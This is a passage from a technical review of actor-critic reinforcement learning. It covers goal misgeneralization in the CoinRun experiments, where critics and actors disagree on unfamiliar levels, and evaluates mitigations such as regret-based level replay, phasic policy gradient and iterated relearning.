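The critic therefore starts with the same proxy as the actor, and in the same proportion. The two cues' shares in the critic become equal after about 330 time units. By then, an actor with the same learning rate would have a p of 0.9997 in the original two-cue task, and the wall would still account for nine tenths of its preference. After about 1,200 units, the wall's share in the critic has fallen to one tenth.

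The transfer is complete only if the coin input has no noise. Lim and colleagues prove that in linear networks, when examples vary within each group, features of the larger groups keep more influence on the output even after training converges. The transfer can also reverse if conflict states enter training later, because a nearby coin then predicts little reward for an agent that walks away from it.

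In this model, the actor learns the wall as a proxy because the data are ambiguous and the cues are unequal. The critic can move away from that proxy if its targets contain a contrast that the actor's targets lack. Saturation preserves the difference between them, and widens it when states that could correct the actor come late or rarely. If those states are common from the start, the actor learns about the coin before its policy saturates on the wall.

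### Relaxing the assumptions

The model holds the actor's input features fixed, but in a network with a hidden layer they grow too. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* derives a case in which a unit's contribution grows in proportion to its own size and to the strength of its input. If both cues start with a contribution of 0.01, this rule gives a split of nearly 80 to 1 at p = 0.999. Under this rule, further training does change the ratio, increasing the wall's share. Hermann and colleagues also found that nonlinear units biased networks towards easily extracted features, and that greater depth strengthened this bias.

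Learned features can also help, because a network may learn to represent the conflict itself. Ordinary states would then interfere less with what it learns from conflicts. In the extreme case, an actor with separate logits for each combination of cues would start at even odds in its first conflict, with the full gradient of 0.25. The proxy carries over to new states only because the actor uses the same weights for all of them.

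If the actor and critic shared a trunk, the critic's updates would also change the features the actor uses. Suppose those updates triple the strength of the coin feature while the actor's head stays as it was at p = 0.999. The coin's contribution rises from 0.7 to 2.1, so the probability of heading for the wall in a conflict falls from 0.996 to 0.984 and the actor's gradient there roughly quadruples. This corrects the policy, but only slightly. Early goals persisted in Brown and Young's agents even though those agents had a shared trunk and an entropy bonus.

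An entropy bonus limits the damage in the model. With a temperature of 0.2, x stops growing at 5. The agent still heads for the wall in 98% of conflicts, but the ordinary states no longer increase the wall's lead, so even rare conflicts start reducing it immediately.

So far, the data have come from the agent's own policy. If the agent made 10% of its moves at random, it would reach an adjacent coin on about one conflict visit in 19 instead of one in 250, giving the actor and the critic far more of the experience they lack. The choice of starting states matters for the same reason. Razin, Alexander and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control*, prove for a standard control problem that how well a learned controller handles new starting states depends on how much exploration the system induces from the training states. If the agent always starts to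 the left of both wall and coin, the corridor induces none of the exploration that would separate the wall from the coin.

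## Evidence that actor and critic disagree off-distribution

The corridor model shows that an actor and a critic can end up with different goals, but it doesn't show that this happens in trained agents. The clearest reported case is the CoinRun experiment by Langosco and colleagues. They examined the actor and critic after training, so they could show that the two disagreed but not when the disagreement began.

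### The coin and the end of the level

CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward is a reward of 10 for reaching the coin, which ends the episode. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent on levels where the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall, then tested it on levels where the coin was in a random accessible place. The agent still made its way competently to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin.

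An agent that ignores coins will still run into some of them. To find out how many, the experimenters measured how often the agent would have hit an invisible coin. The agent missed the visible coin somewhat less often than in this baseline, so the coin may have had a small influence on its behaviour.

They also trained agents with randomly placed coins in a fraction of the levels. With a share of 2%, the agents missed the coin far less often, and larger shares helped more. In the two-cue model, a similar share of conflict states hardly helps, so the model again predicts worse results than real networks achieve. These levels were included throughout training, so the result doesn't show whether 2% would be enough for an agent that had already learned to always go right.

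Other researchers have reproduced the behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained ten agents using a different actor-critic algorithm, V-MPO, and a network with memory, then tested each on 1,000 episodes. These agents also headed for the end of the level. They earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible, so they seem not to have steered towards it. When the coin's position varied within the last 20% of each training level, the agents learned to collect coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports the original behaviour in another agent, trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. Both replications report the policy's behaviour but not the critic's predictions.

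### The critic at the wall

In the first of three tests of the critic, Langosco and colleagues recorded its output for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The predicted value was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

The experimenters next computed attribution maps, which show how strongly each pixel of an image affects the predicted value. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. This evidence is weaker because the maps did not reliably show whether an object raised or lowered the value. The experimenters conclude only that the wall appeared to matter more than the coin, and that the coin might still have mattered somewhat.

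Finally, they made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and walked through every time. In the typical episode they plot, the critic's value peaked after about 35 steps, when the agent was just to the left of the wall, and was lower on the other side. An agent that chose its moves by the critic's predictions would have stayed at the wall or gone back to it. They describe the actor's proxy as "move right" and the critic's as "move to the wall".

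Neither the actor's proxy nor the critic's is the coin. Even 200 million steps of training did not bring the critic closer to the rewarded goal, because the coin was always beside the wall during training. Late learning may still tend to have that effect in other settings.

The critic may have assigned a high value to the wall partly because it signalled that no dangers were left. With a reward of 10 and γ = 0.999, an agent that is certain to reach the coin in 35 steps has a value of 10 × 0.999³⁵, or about 9.66. Discounting raises the value by less than 4% on the way to the coin, so it can't explain why the value is much higher at the end than elsewhere. The risk of dying could explain it. If the agent dies in one level out of five, the average value at the start is at most 8, and it rises towards 10 as the agent gets past the obstacles.

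### Had the policy settled?

The late-training account requires the actor to have become nearly deterministic while the critic was still learning. Langosco and colleagues plot the agent's return during training, but they report no policy entropies and no wall tests on earlier checkpoints (saved copies of the network). According to their appendix, the actor and critic shared a convolutional trunk, and the entropy bonus had a coefficient of 0.01.

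That bonus may have kept the policy from saturating in much of each level. On a safe stretch of ground, one step to the left delays the coin by two steps, which reduces a return of 10 by about 0.02. If left and right were the only actions, the bonus would balance this gap at a logit difference of 0.02/0.01 = 2, or a probability of 0.88 for moving right. Just before a deadly obstacle, the gap can be close to 10, so the bonus has little effect. The experimenters normalised rewards, which changes the scale of the gap, so 0.88 is only a rough guide. But it suggests that a CoinRun policy could be saturated at the obstacles and unsaturated between them.

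The perfect record at the wall is consistent with this. An agent that moves right with probability 0.88 and left with probability 0.12 makes a net gain of about three steps to the right for every four it takes, so it would also get through an open wall practically every time.

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained a PPO agent on the usual CoinRun levels, then let it ask a more capable agent for help in levels with randomly placed coins. It asked whenever its action probabilities were more spread out than usual in training. Most requests came at the far right wall, where the agent found no coin, and very few came when it passed the coin on the way. This suggests indirectly that the policy is less certain than usual at the wall, which is where the actor and critic disagreed in the other experiment. It doesn't rule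 out saturation during training, because a policy can be nearly certain in every training state and still be undecided in an unfamiliar one.

The same study suggests that the actor's features may not represent the coin. Trinh and colleagues also trained two policies, directly on the test levels, to decide when the agent should ask for help. One received the raw image and asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received the features from the agent's second-to-last layer and asked 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent, mostly near ledges. This is what one would expect if the features contained little information about the coin, although ledges may just have been a more convenient cue. If the features do lack this information, the critic's head in an agent with a shared trunk could not learn to track the coin,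 however long it trained, unless its own gradient added that information to the features.

### Five explanations for the wall result

According to the late-training account, the actor learned early that moving right works and then received almost no further training signal, while the critic kept refining its predictions until they were highest at a particular location. At least four other explanations fit the published results.

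The actor and critic could disagree as early as the first update because they have different targets. As in the corridor, the critic has to predict more than a direction. Garcin and colleagues' finding that separate actors and critics specialise in different information fits this explanation.

The experimenters attribute the disagreement to **different inductive biases** in the actor and critic. But both heads of their agent were feedforward networks on the same trunk, and they differed mostly in what they had to learn and the loss they were trained on, so this explanation is hard to separate from different targets. A bias should also appear consistently across separately trained agents. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* examined over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, in which maze agents had preferred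 an object of the familiar colour to one of the familiar shape. Changing only the random seed could change that preference. The wall test counts episodes, not separately trained agents, so the critic's peak could also be an accident of the seed.

The agent never got past a solid wall in training, so no training target constrained the critic's output for states on the other side. A lower value there could simply be how this network responds to an unfamiliar image.

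Training episodes ended at the coin, beside the wall, and the value is highest just before the reward. The critic may have learned this correctly and still predict a high value there during the test. If the agent has already passed the coin and keeps going right, its true value is zero on both sides of the wall. In that case, the critic's estimate before the wall is too high, and the drop behind the wall brings it closer to the true value.

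Three experiments could help distinguish these explanations. The first repeats the wall test at successive checkpoints. The second trains the agent with an entropy floor, a lower limit on policy entropy that keeps the actor's gradient from fading. The third stops updating the critic soon after the agent has learned to reach the coin. The predictions in the table follow from the reasoning above, and no published work has tested them on CoinRun.

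| Explanation | Wall test at successive checkpoints | With an entropy floor | With the critic frozen early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late training | The peak at the wall forms or sharpens after the policy has settled | Less disagreement, provided that the data give the actor something more to learn | The peak stays weak or never forms |
| Different targets | Disagreement appears as soon as the critic predicts returns well, even while entropy is high | Little change | Disagreement remains |
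| Different inductive biases | Disagreement appears early and in most seeds | Little change | Disagreement remains |
| Critic outside its training states | Values behind the wall vary between checkpoints and seeds without a clear trend | No systematic change, since the training wall is still solid | Values behind the wall remain arbitrary |
| Peak where episodes ended | The peak appears once the agent often reaches the coin, then stays | Little change if the agent still reaches the coin | The peak remains |

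The checkpoint test is the most informative, since only the late-training account links the disagreement to the moment when the policy settles. A late change in the critic would be only partial evidence for that account, because critics can learn slowly for other reasons. An experimenter could also test the actor by briefly training each checkpoint on levels that reward stopping at the wall and measuring how quickly the actor responds. If the late-training account is right, later checkpoints should respond more slowly.

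An entropy floor in CoinRun is a weak test of the late-training account. Moving right was always correct in training, so, as in the two-cue model, even an actor with a strong gradient had nothing further to learn. If the floor made no difference, that result would not count against the account. The test becomes useful only if training includes some levels in which going right past a certain point is a mistake.

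Freezing the critic creates a different problem, because the actor relies on it for advantages. In a shared network, the output of a frozen value head would also keep changing as the trunk changed. A cleaner design would train two critics, each in its own network. The experimenter would then freeze one and use it only for measurement, while the other continued to supply advantages.

### A critic followed through training

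In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) ran something close to the checkpoint test in another game, Crafter. Crafter is a simplified, two-dimensional version of Minecraft with 22 achievements, each worth a reward of 1 the first time the agent reaches it in an episode. A PPO agent played it for 100 billion steps. The experimenters then edited single details of a game state and recorded how the critic's prediction changed.

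A diamond, for instance, is worth something only to an agent with an iron pickaxe. In 95.6% of the test states, the critic predicted a higher value with both the diamond and the pickaxe than with only one of them or neither. For iron, which requires a stone pickaxe, the figure was 87.7%. The diamond result suggests that the critic had not merely associated diamonds with reward, since adding a diamond would then always raise its prediction.

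Naderi and colleagues repeated these tests on checkpoints from throughout training and plotted the results next to the agent's success at obtaining each item. The critic's rankings were noisy while the agent had never obtained the item and became more reliable as the agent began to succeed. This is expected, since the critic predicts returns under the current policy.

The Crafter comparison tests the critic against the rules of the game but doesn't measure the actor's preferences in the edited states. If it included those preferences, the method would suit CoinRun well. An experimenter could add or remove the coin and the wall in the same image at each checkpoint, and record the critic's value, the actor's probabilities and the policy's entropy. The method would also suit the maze experiments of Brown and Young, who recorded 298 agents' choices between pairs of objects but not the critics'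 predictions for those objects.

In Crafter, the actor and critic agreed even when the agent behaved oddly, and both were responding correctly to a badly chosen reward. The agent ended 69% of its episodes by walking into lava, and the critic's prediction just before was negative in 72% of cases. Late in an episode there was little left to gain, and losing health reduced the reward, while dying in lava carried no penalty. When the experimenters added a penalty of 2 for dying, the behaviour stopped.

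### Policies that fail where their critics still help

Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent only on a fixed set of recorded experience. Researchers have usually blamed its failures on inaccurate value functions. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation by separately varying the amount of data used to train the value function and the policy. They combined three ways of learning values with three ways of turning values into actions, across 15,488 training runs in eight simulated environments.

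The three ways of choosing actions use the value function differently. Weighted imitation copies the recorded actions but gives more weight to those with high advantages. The value-gradient method moves the policy's actions toward higher predicted value while keeping them close to the recorded ones. Test-time selection trains a policy only to imitate, then samples several actions from it at each test step and takes the one with the highest predicted value. The table gives scores for implicit Q-learning, one of the value-learning methods, averaged over all data sizes. Scores are comparable only within a row.

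| Task | Weighted imitation | Test-time selection | Value gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robot, exploratory data | 99 | 140 | 191 |
| Four-legged robot in a maze, varying goals | 51 | 58 | 58 |
| Four-legged robot in a maze, one task | 12 | 24 | 17 |
| Robot arm in a kitchen | 80 | 75 | 86 |
| Hopping robot | 53 | 43 | 52 |

The same value function led to very different results depending on how the policy used it. Across all 16 combinations of task and value-learning method, test-time selection scored higher than weighted imitation in nine, lower in six, and the same in one. Using the value function at test time can therefore work better than training a policy on it beforehand, but not reliably.

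To find where the policies went wrong, Park and colleagues then measured the distance between the policy's actions and an expert's in three sets of states: the training data, held-out data of the same kind, and the states the policy visited during a test. When agents continued training through direct interaction on six tasks, this distance often shrank in the visited states but stayed flat in the other two sets. The policies had apparently already learned what they could about familiar states, and their performance depended on how they acted in unfamiliar ones.

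Another experiment shows how much this can depend on features. The experimenters encoded a robot's position in the maze as 64 numbers instead of two, without adding or removing information. Policies trained by imitation on the two encodings had nearly identical errors on training and held-out data, but those using the 64-number encoding made much smaller errors in the states they visited during the test and performed much better.

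If the policy fails in unfamiliar states and the value function is still informative there, the value function can correct the policy during the test. One method from the paper adjusts each action a by a small step along the slope of the frozen value function:

$$a \leftarrow a + \beta\, \frac{\partial Q(s,a)}{\partial a}$$

where β sets the size of the step. Another continues to train the policy on the states it meets, again with the value function frozen and with a penalty for moving too far from the original policy. On eight tasks, with eight runs each, these methods improved on the ordinary policy in many cases, often by a wide margin.

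These results matter for the CoinRun question because they show that a critic can contain useful information about unfamiliar states in which its actor fails. They do not test saturation, because the actions were continuous and the softmax factor p(1 − p) played no part. In the main comparison, the policies trained by weighted imitation and by the value gradient also had a fixed spread, so they could not become nearly deterministic. The value function was complete before the policy learned from it, which is the reverse of the order in the late-training account. A gap between what a critic has learned and what an actor does can therefore arise without the actor's signal fading.

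These value functions also rate actions directly, whereas PPO's critic would need a prediction of where each action leads to do so. The critic does not always generalise better than the actor. *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the generalisation of values a fundamental bottleneck when an agent must reach many different goals. In a maze task, standard networks spread high values too widely, and a different architecture gave much more accurate value estimates.

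### Language models and chess

Several recent studies compare value predictions with choices in other kinds of networks. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) is the closest to CoinRun in its training method. In it, Gao, Zhang and colleagues used PPO to train a 4-billion-parameter language model on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. They then froze the policy and let it propose four actions at each step, tried each action in a copy of the environment, and had the critic rate the resulting states.

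| How the agent chose among its four proposals | Success |
|---|---|
| First proposal | 54.4% |
| Majority vote | 56.9% |
| Critic's rating of the real next state | 70.4% |
| Critic's rating of a next state predicted by a trained model | 66.4% |
| Critic's rating of the real next state, with newly revealed objects removed | 59.1% |

The critic could evidently improve on the actor's choices, but part of the gain came from looking ahead. Opening a cupboard in a copy of the environment reveals what is inside, which the actor can't know when it chooses. Removing newly revealed objects eliminated most of the advantage. However, using predicted states, in which hidden objects could only be guessed, preserved most of it, so the gain did not come only from seeing hidden objects.

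The critic's ratings were still unreliable for close decisions. Among 195 pairs of actions with different estimated success rates, it ranked 57% correctly. It ranked 11 of 12 pairs correctly when one action had succeeded in all three trial continuations and the other in none. The experiment shows a gap between actor and critic, but it does not show that saturation caused the gap. The policy succeeded in only about half of its tasks, and Gao and colleagues did not relate the critic's advantage to the policy's certainty.

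Such a gap need not be a contradiction. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines a chess network whose policy and value heads share an encoder. For a group of puzzles that the policy gets wrong, the value head gave the higher rating to the position after the correct move in 97.0% of cases. But it gave the puzzle positions an average win probability of only 21.6%, versus 63.0% for puzzles that the policy solves. Both ratings make sense if the value head predicts the outcome of the network's own kind of play. The position after the winning move is good, but the puzzle position is bad because the policy is unlikely to play that move.

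The value of the current state already takes the actor's habits into account, so detecting a disagreement requires comparing the states that different actions lead to. The wall test does this by comparing a position at the wall with one beyond it. The chess network learned its policy by predicting the results of a search, not from advantages, so vanishing advantages can't explain its gap.

In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) looked for information about the value of actions in the activations of language models that had no critic. They fitted linear probes, simple models that read a quantity from a network's activations, to predict which move in a small grid world led closest to the goal. Across three models, the probe was right and the model's choice wrong in 34% to 58% of states, while the model was right and the probe wrong in less than 2%. In a simulated online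 shop, the corresponding figures were 40% to 44% and 8% to 13%.

This asymmetry arises partly because the probes were trained on correct answers, while the models received no training on the task. A probe also shows only that information is present, not that the model computes a value and then does not use it. When Luo and colleagues shifted the activations along the probe's direction, the effects on the models' choices were limited and inconsistent. The study therefore supports only the conclusion that a network's features can contain the information needed for a better choice while its policy makes little use of it.

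Actor and critic can also agree and both be wrong. *Behavioral Cloning Outperforms Entropy-Regularized RL* (2026) describes an agent that had learned to dose a simulated tumour treatment by imitating a successful teacher. Further training with soft actor-critic replaced the curative dosing with a low dose that controlled the tumour without curing it. The critic assigned a higher value to the agent's dose than to the teacher's in 96% of states along the teacher's course of treatment. Soft actor-critic passes the critic's errors on to the actor. PPO has no such link in states that the agent never visits, so its actor and critic can generalise differently there.

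## Ways to give the actor new contrasts or the critic's knowledge

When an actor has settled on a proxy but its critic has kept learning, a designer can give the actor data in which the proxy fails, train its features on the critic's targets, or replace its network with a fresh one. Entropy bonuses and action-conditioned TD error limit saturation, and test-time selection uses the critic to override the actor's choices, but none of these three teaches the actor a contrast that is missing from its data. Researchers developed most of the methods below to raise reward or save computation, so the published results rarely show what happens to a proxy.

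### Filtering out prompts without a signal

In language-model training with GRPO, zero-variance groups become more common as a model masters its prompts. *DAPO* (2025) removes them with dynamic sampling, which drops every prompt whose answers are all correct or all wrong and samples new prompts until the batch is full. In the main experiment, a 32-billion-parameter model wrote 16 answers to each of 512 prompts per round. With four other changes to GRPO already in place, adding dynamic sampling raised the score on AIME 2024 from 42% to 50%.

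A settled model makes mixed groups expensive. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates how many answers a model must write to one prompt, on average, before it has at least one right and one wrong:

$$\mathbb{E}[N] = \frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 1$$

Sampling a prompt until it has both a correct and an incorrect answer takes on average 3 answers at a success rate of p = 0.5, about 100 at 0.99 and about 1,000 at 0.999. DAPO samples other prompts instead of continuing with the same one, but it still uses compute to generate the answers it discards.

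For a model with a proxy, dynamic sampling changes little. The dropped groups add nothing to the reward gradient, so removing them makes each batch's gradient larger and less noisy but doesn't change its average direction. If ordinary prompts outweigh conflicts in the gradient by 20 to 1 before filtering, they still do afterwards. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that DAPO biases training towards problems of medium difficulty, but by the same reasoning GRPO has that bias even without the filter. Its own method gives harder prompts more attempts, which can increase their influence if the model occasionally succeeds on them.

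*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) raises another objection to dynamic sampling. It proves that on hard prompts the method increases the average penalty on wrong answers far more than the average reward for right ones. A rare right answer almost always belongs to a mixed group, while most wrong answers belong to all-wrong groups, where the advantage is zero. Dynamic sampling removes the all-wrong groups, which raises the average penalty about 15-fold with groups of eight and a success rate of 1%. The paper concludes that the model learns to avoid the wrong answers it has produced instead of strengthening the rare right ones. However, the advantages in each remaining group still sum to zero, so the total weight on right answers grows as much as the total weight on wrong ones.

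*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that dynamic sampling hindered further improvement after accuracy peaked around step 75. The paper suggests that the filter may remove all the correct answers to a prompt and leave only inferior ones. This explanation doesn't fit DAPO's procedure, which drops whole groups of answers.

### Choosing and weighting prompts

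Koyluoglu selects prompts before the model answers them, which avoids generating answers that would be discarded. The method sorts prompts into nine bins by how many of eight answers the model got right before training. During training, it estimates how much rewards vary within each bin and favours the bins with the most variation, while occasionally retrying the others. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, this removed 55% to 96% of zero-variance groups. The best accuracy on held-out mathematics problems rose from 41.6% to 42.9%, compared with 37.5% before training. DAPO needed about twice as many answers to reach the same accuracy.

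This kind of selection could be counterproductive for a model with a proxy. A conflict prompt that the model confidently gets wrong produces almost no variation in reward, so the method would rarely choose from a bin full of such prompts. Koyluoglu also notes that no selection method can create a gradient on a prompt that the model never solves.

Reweighting prompts can change the balance between ordinary prompts and conflicts. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) shows that the plain policy gradient weights each prompt by p(1 − p). MaxRL divides this by p, which leaves 1 − p, the weight that cross-entropy gives a classifier's examples. That weight gives rare conflicts far more influence, as in the earlier comparison of classifiers and actors.

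In practice the algorithm has to estimate p from a group of answers. If a group of eight contains a success, the estimate is at least 1/8, so dividing by it multiplies the weight by at most eight. At p = 0.001, more than 99% of groups contain no success, so the correction is weakest for the prompts where the model is most confidently wrong.

Decugis and colleagues tested such weightings on models of 7 to 35 billion parameters. Concentrating on prompts with success rates between 0.25 and 0.4 gave the highest chance of at least one success in 100 tries. Their method, FADE, adjusts the weights during training and outperformed the best fixed weightings at every number of tries. These experiments measured success and diversity on coding and mathematics, not the use of proxies. The experiments also can't show whether better prompts bring an actor and a critic closer together, because the group-based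 algorithms have no critic.

### Training on levels with high regret

An agent that confidently follows a proxy in a conflict state may get the same low reward every time, but it falls far short of what it could earn. This shortfall is its regret:

$$\text{Regret}(\pi, \ell) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi', \ell) - V(\pi, \ell)$$

where V(π, ℓ) is the expected return of policy π in level ℓ. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* examines whether training on high-regret levels prevents an agent from learning a proxy.

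The paper calls a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. In a C-distinguishing level, at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than C short of the best return for the true goal. Suppose a share α of training levels and a larger share β of deployment levels are C-distinguishing, the rest are non-distinguishing, and returns lie between 0 and 1. By the first theorem, if α ≤ ε, at least one policy within ε of the best expected return in training is optimal for the proxy in deployment and falls more than βC short of the best true return there.

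The proof constructs a policy that pursues the proxy in every level. It loses no return in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in the others, so its average loss in training is at most α. If 1% of training levels are distinguishing, an algorithm that gets within 0.01 of the best return may have learned only to pursue the proxy. The theorem doesn't establish whether training will find this policy or a better one.

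The second theorem concerns minimax expected regret, where an adversary chooses the mix of levels on which the policy's regret is highest and training minimises that regret. Any policy within ε of the optimum for this objective is also within ε of the best return in deployment, for every mix of the levels available to the adversary. The proof assumes that the agent can observe which level it is in. A single policy can then be optimal in all levels, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero, and a policy within ε of that optimum has a regret of at most ε on every mix. The guarantee is weaker if the agent observes the level only partially.

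The experiments used PPO agents that controlled a mouse in mazes of 13 by 13 cells:

| Environment | Rewarded goal | Proxy | Typical training level | Distinguishing level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Go to the top left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese elsewhere |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Go to the dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart |
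| Keys and chests | Open chests, using up one key for each | Collect keys as well | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

The experimenters varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. Agents trained for 200 million steps in the cheese mazes and 400 million in the third environment. The standard method, domain randomization, draws new levels at random from this mix. A second method, robust prioritized level replay, keeps a buffer of 4,096 levels with the highest estimated regret and updates the policy only on those. A third, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to the buffered levels and keeps the variants with high regret. In the main experiments, these edits could make more distinguishing levels from existing ones but could not turn ordinary levels into distinguishing ones.

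One version estimated regret by subtracting the agent's current average return from the highest return it had ever achieved in the level. The other computed the true maximum return with a search algorithm, which is possible in small mazes but rarely elsewhere.

In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods succeeded with 1% distinguishing levels, while domain randomization needed about 10%. ACCEL with exact regret generalized well in all three environments at every positive share of distinguishing levels tested, down to 0.001%. At low shares in the dish maze, most regret-based methods prevented misgeneralization better within 200 million training steps than domain randomization did with 1,500 million.

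The strength of the proxy also affected robustness. Observations in the dish maze encoded the dish's position in six input channels but the cheese's position in only one. When the dish also had only one channel, even domain randomization was fairly robust. This fits the two-cue model, in which the actor relies more on the stronger cue.

The regret-based methods failed when distinguishing levels were too rare to get into the buffer. When there were no distinguishing levels at all, only a version of ACCEL whose edits could create them succeeded. In keys and chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomization. The agent rarely achieved a high return in distinguishing levels by chance, so the estimated maximum return was too low and the method underestimated regret there. Even with better methods, some agents still failed when the cheese was in particular positions.

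Maximising the worst-case return did not work either. The adversary then tended to select levels in which no policy could earn any reward. In the corner maze, the cheese was unreachable in about 80% of the buffered levels for most training mixes.

Saturation could cause the same estimation error. In the corridor example, the saturated actor will probably not have reached the coin after 100 visits to a conflict level. Its highest recorded return and its estimated regret there would then both be 0, even though its true regret is 0.996.

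An earlier form of prioritized level replay scores levels by the average size of their estimated advantages, so the score depends on how far the critic has adjusted. While the corridor's critic still predicts success in a conflict, each move to the wall has an estimated advantage of about −1, and the level gets a high score. Once the critic predicts failure there, the average size falls to about 0.008, although the regret is unchanged. The critic's late learning would therefore remove most of the priority from levels the actor hasn't learned yet.

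If regret-based replay does find conflict levels, it should bring both the actor and the critic closer to the rewarded goal. The actor would get more practice where the proxy fails, and the critic would see more cases where the proxy and the return diverge. This is a prediction, because the experiments measured returns and not critics. They also used regret-based selection from the start of training, so they don't show how quickly it would correct an actor that had already saturated. The method also needs a reward that still reliably distinguishes levels.

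### Training the actor's features on the critic's targets

Phasic policy gradient (PPG), the variant of PPO with separate networks, transfers information from value learning to the actor. Cobbe and colleagues add a second output head to the actor's network, which predicts value. For several rounds, the actor and critic train as in PPO. An auxiliary phase then trains the actor's network on all the states collected in those rounds, with the loss

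$$L_{\text{joint}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\hat{\mathbb{E}}\left[(V_{\text{aux}} - V^{\text{targ}})^2\right] + \beta\,\hat{\mathbb{E}}\left[\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}}, \pi)\right]$$

The first term trains the features to predict value. The second penalises changes to the action probabilities, so that the policy stays roughly the same while its features change. The agent uses the additional value predictions only to train the features.

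PPG learned faster than PPO in nearly every Procgen game. More passes over the data in the auxiliary phase helped, up to about six, but running the phase too often hurt performance. Cobbe and colleagues suspect that frequent auxiliary phases interfere with the policy's learning. They also think that better features for the actor mattered more in Procgen than the critic's extra training in that phase.

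The auxiliary phase supplies a gradient that doesn't fade as the actor saturates, but its KL penalty weakens. Reducing the difference between two logits by 1 gives a KL divergence of 0.12 nats when the two actions are equally likely, but only 0.0007 nats when the favoured action has a probability of 0.999. The auxiliary phase can therefore shift a saturated actor's logits considerably without noticeably changing its behaviour in training. In unfamiliar states, where the actor may be less certain, the same shift could change its choices for better or worse.

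PPG can make the actor's features represent the rewarded goal if predicting the value targets requires it. That alone doesn't make the policy head use the new feature, and the KL penalty discourages changes to its choices. Value targets can also reinforce a proxy. In CoinRun, the critic assigned high values to the end wall, so training the actor's features on similar targets might strengthen their representation of the wall instead of the coin.

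### Passing on level-specific features

The critic's targets also reward recognising individual levels, as in the example of the two Ninja backgrounds. Garcin and colleagues make the risk precise with an identity from information theory. Let Z be the actor's features, V the return and L the identity of the training level. Then

$$I(Z;V) = I(Z;V \mid L) + \big[I(Z;L) - I(Z;L \mid V)\big]$$

where I denotes mutual information. The first term on the right is information about value that holds regardless of the level. The bracket is information about value that depends on recognising the level, and it can increase when the actor's features learn to predict value.

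They also prove that the average return in training levels exceeds the average over all levels by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\, I(Z;L)}$$

where |L| is the number of training levels and values lie between −D/2 and D/2. With values of up to 10, so that D = 20, features that perfectly identify 200 equally likely levels allow a gap of up to 4.6. With 10,000 levels, the limit is 0.9. These are upper limits, so an actor whose features identify the level may still generalise well.

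In Procgen, PPG's additional updates increased the information about the level in the actor's features. The actor performed better and held more information about value only when the auxiliary phase used large, varied batches. Garcin and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from information that holds across levels. The kind of information may matter less, they conclude, because training the features to predict how observations change also helped when batches were large.

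Aitchison and Sweetser transfer the critic's current predictions to the actor rather than targets from several earlier policies, which can conflict with the current policy's values. The states for this transfer need not come from the current policy, so a designer could include levels in which the coin is away from the wall. But if the critic has never trained on such levels, its predictions there are unreliable, and the transfer would copy them into the actor's features.

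Raileanu and Fergus instead use advantage predictions, which depend less on the length of a level. However, the signal from these predictions fades along with the actor's. With two actions, p = 0.999 and an action gap of 1, predicting zero for every action gives an average squared error of only 0.001.

They also add a loss that discourages level-specific features. A second network, the discriminator, receives the features of two observations from the same episode and predicts which came first. The loss trains the actor's features to make this prediction as uncertain as possible, which removes information about how many steps remain. This protects against memorised level lengths but could also remove useful information. In the corridor, the critic learned to separate the coin from the wall because their distances differed in some episodes, and the loss discourages the actor's features from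 carrying information about distance.

### Copying the policy into a fresh network

If early training has left an actor with poor features, a new network might learn the same behaviour using better ones. Igl and colleagues' iterated relearning (ITER) repeatedly replaces the network during training. Each time, a freshly initialised student learns to match the action probabilities and values of the current network, the teacher, on the teacher's recent data, while also training on reward. The student then becomes the next teacher. In Procgen with 500 training levels, ITER improved average performance on unseen levels across six games. In one of them, Climber, performance improved on unseen levels but not on training levels, as one would expect if the student had learned better features.

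Igl and colleagues tested the idea more directly with image classifiers. As teachers, they used the networks that generalised poorly after early training on altered data. They then trained new students only on the labels that these teachers chose for the training images. The students matched the test accuracy of a network trained on correct data throughout, so the teachers' labels were good enough to learn from even though their features were not.

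In a related experiment, they trained networks first on altered data and then on correct data. Final test accuracy dropped markedly when the features from the first phase were relevant to the final task but suboptimal. When the features were almost useless for that task, the networks recovered well, which suggests that a general loss of flexibility, such as saturated or inactive neurons, was not the main cause of the drop. Both results fit their account of legacy features.

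A proxy that always coincides with the goal is different, because it works perfectly on the training data. The student receives the same two cues as the teacher and copies actions that fit both equally well. In the two-cue model, its preference again splits 9 to 1 in favour of the wall. A fresh network can avoid the proxy only if it has a different inductive bias, or if the teacher relied on the proxy because of the order in which it learned.

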